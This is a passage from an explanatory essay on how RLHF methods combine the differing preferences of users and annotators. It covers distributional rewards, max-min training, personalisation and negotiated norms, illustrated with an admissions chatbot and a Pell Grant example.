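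Estimating a range of utilities for each response can reveal context that nobody recorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in utility came from the responses themselves. When they modelled each range as a bell curve, the figure was 89 per cent for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when they mixed the two datasets without labels. They then ranked responses by the bottom 1 per cent of each range, which penalises responses that some raters may strongly dislike.

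| Trained on both kinds of data | Jailbreaks where the harmful response scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Utility levels, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Utility levels, bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious ranking, since both versions did worse than a single score when they used the mean. Cautious ranking suits jailbreaks, but it wouldn't help the students who needed information about the Pell Grant. The answer with that information has a value of 0 for 80 per cent of students, while the answer without it has a value of 0 for only 20 per cent. Both answers therefore score 0 at the bottom 1 per cent, and at the 30th percentile the answer without the information scores 1 while the other still scores 0.

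We also can't tell from a range of utilities which users are at which end. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a hidden variable that summarises each user's tastes, and make both the reward and the chatbot's behaviour depend on it. They report more accurate rewards on language datasets with diverse users, and use the same framework to choose informative questions to ask.

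In a later test, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that if the reward model is too flexible and each person has given few answers, the model can learn to ignore the user variable. The method then reverts to one reward for everyone. This matters in practice because a developer most needs a good summary of a person's tastes when that person has answered only a few questions.

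### Helping the worst-off group

Even if we knew every group's rewards exactly, we would still have to decide how one chatbot should treat them all. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) makes this point and proposes maximin, which means doing as well as possible for the worst-off group. Its method alternates between estimating which group gave each answer and refitting a reward model for each group. It then trains the chatbot to maximise the lowest average reward among the groups, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

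The rule can produce surprising results. Suppose the admissions chatbot mentions the grant in a share p of its answers. Low-income students get an average of 10p and high-income students get 1 − p. Ignoring the drift penalty, the rule maximises the lower of these averages by making them equal, at p = 1/11. The chatbot then mentions the grant in only about 9 per cent of its answers, and each group gets about 0.91. If it maximised average utility instead, it would mention the grant every time, and low-income students would get 10.

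*MPO* (2025) shows that the max-min policy maximises a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights set to make the highest achievable sum as low as possible. In this example the weights are 1/11 for low-income students and 10/11 for high-income students. Low-income students therefore get less weight than their 20 per cent share of users, even though the rule is meant to protect the worst-off group.

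The result also depends on where each group's scale starts, as it did for the summaries. If we subtract 10 from both of the low-income students' utilities, they get −10 without the information and 0 with it. No student would answer any comparison differently, but max-min training would now include the information every time. Shirali and colleagues proved that, among rules that combine people's rewards for each response separately, only weighted sums avoid this problem.

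A developer could avoid the problem by measuring each group's gain over the original chatbot, since comparisons reveal gains. The theorem allows this because the method judges each response against others, as the Borda count does. But if the original chatbot mentioned the grant half the time, any change would make one group worse off, so this version of max-min training would leave the chatbot unchanged.

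*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that max-min training does much worse when some groups supply far less data than others. It proposes learning traits that the groups share, so that data from a large group also improves the estimates for a small one. This seems important because a disadvantaged group may well have few members among the annotators.

A weighted sum doesn't require equal weights. A developer who thinks the grant matters more to low-income students because they have less money can say so and increase their weight. Shirali and colleagues usually prefer equal weights, but they accept that choosing the weights is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might reasonably favour disadvantaged people.

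### Decisions that can differ between users

Often nobody has to choose a rule, because different users can get different answers. In the example with three types of reader, the best single summary length gives a mean reward of 1.33. If every reader gets their favourite length, the rewards are 4, 4 and 1, and the mean is 3. In the admissions example, showing the grant information only to low-income students raises the mean from 2.0 to 2.8.

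This works only if the chatbot can tell users apart. If it misjudged a share e of each income group, the mean would be 2.8 × (1 − e), so showing everyone the information would be better if e were above 29 per cent. A chatbot that can estimate a student's chance of having a low income should include the information whenever that chance is above 1 in 11.

Other decisions affect people besides the user. Whether a chatbot should help write a threatening letter can't depend only on what the user wants, because the recipient has interests too. Shirali and colleagues name truth and safety as areas where a broadly accepted standard may matter more than individual preferences. A single moderation policy or a printed guide for all applicants must also serve people who disagree. With separate records of people's preferences, a developer can see who gains and who loses from each option, but someone still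 has to decide how to weigh those gains and losses or choose another rule.

### Negotiated norms instead of aggregation

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as the thing to combine. A preference records only that someone ranks one option above another, not why, so it is a poor guide to what they would want in a new situation. One high-income student might skip the grant information because he doesn't qualify, and another because she disapproves of public aid. A dataset would record the same answer for both, even with names attached, but only the first would want the information if his family lost its income.

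They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several values, such as honesty or comfort, then weighs those values against one another as far as possible, and finally chooses. The second stage can fail. Someone deciding whether to stay poor in a democracy or move to a richer country without political freedom may think that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good either. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or ranked.

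Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward for narrow tasks where people readily make trade-offs, such as travel planning, so the three friends could keep their table. For broader systems, they want the people affected to negotiate standards suited to the system's role, and developers to follow those standards. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should respect its user's values without harming others. Developers would still use annotators' answers, but as evidence of whether a response meets the standard.

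The approach has a clear advantage in the admissions case. A good college adviser tells applicants about financial aid they may qualify for, even if most of them would rather read something else. If people accept that norm, the developer doesn't need to know whether the information is worth 10 points or 1,000. In a similar example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted short stories. Adding up their enjoyment would favour allowing it, while a negotiated rule could give copyright holders a veto.

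But people also disagree about norms. If three groups rank three proposed standards as Condorcet's voters ranked A, B and C, every standard loses a majority vote to another. Bargaining can settle the matter, but the result depends on what each side gets if talks fail, which favours those who can wait longer. Vetoes have a similar bias because they protect the existing arrangement.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that where a system barely affects outsiders, people who disagree can each use their own system. Where it does affect outsiders, they hope the parties will at least agree on minimal safety standards. For cases that no actual agreement covers, they suggest that developers could follow the norms people would agree to. But a developer would have to predict that agreement from what people want and how much they would concede, which brings back much of the original problem.

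They also argue that people will find it easier to agree on norms than on a scale for ranking every consequence. That is plausible, but few developers need such a scale. The admissions company has to compare students' interests only in the answers its chatbot gives.

Agreeing on wording doesn't settle particular cases either. Everyone may accept that a chatbot shouldn't produce hateful text, yet the annotators of HateXplain often disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Developers who pool such judgments to train the chatbot again need a rule for combining them. For serious disagreements about harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to the people most affected, or even following whoever objects most strongly. Developers would need to record who the annotators are for the first option, and compare how strongly different people object for the second.
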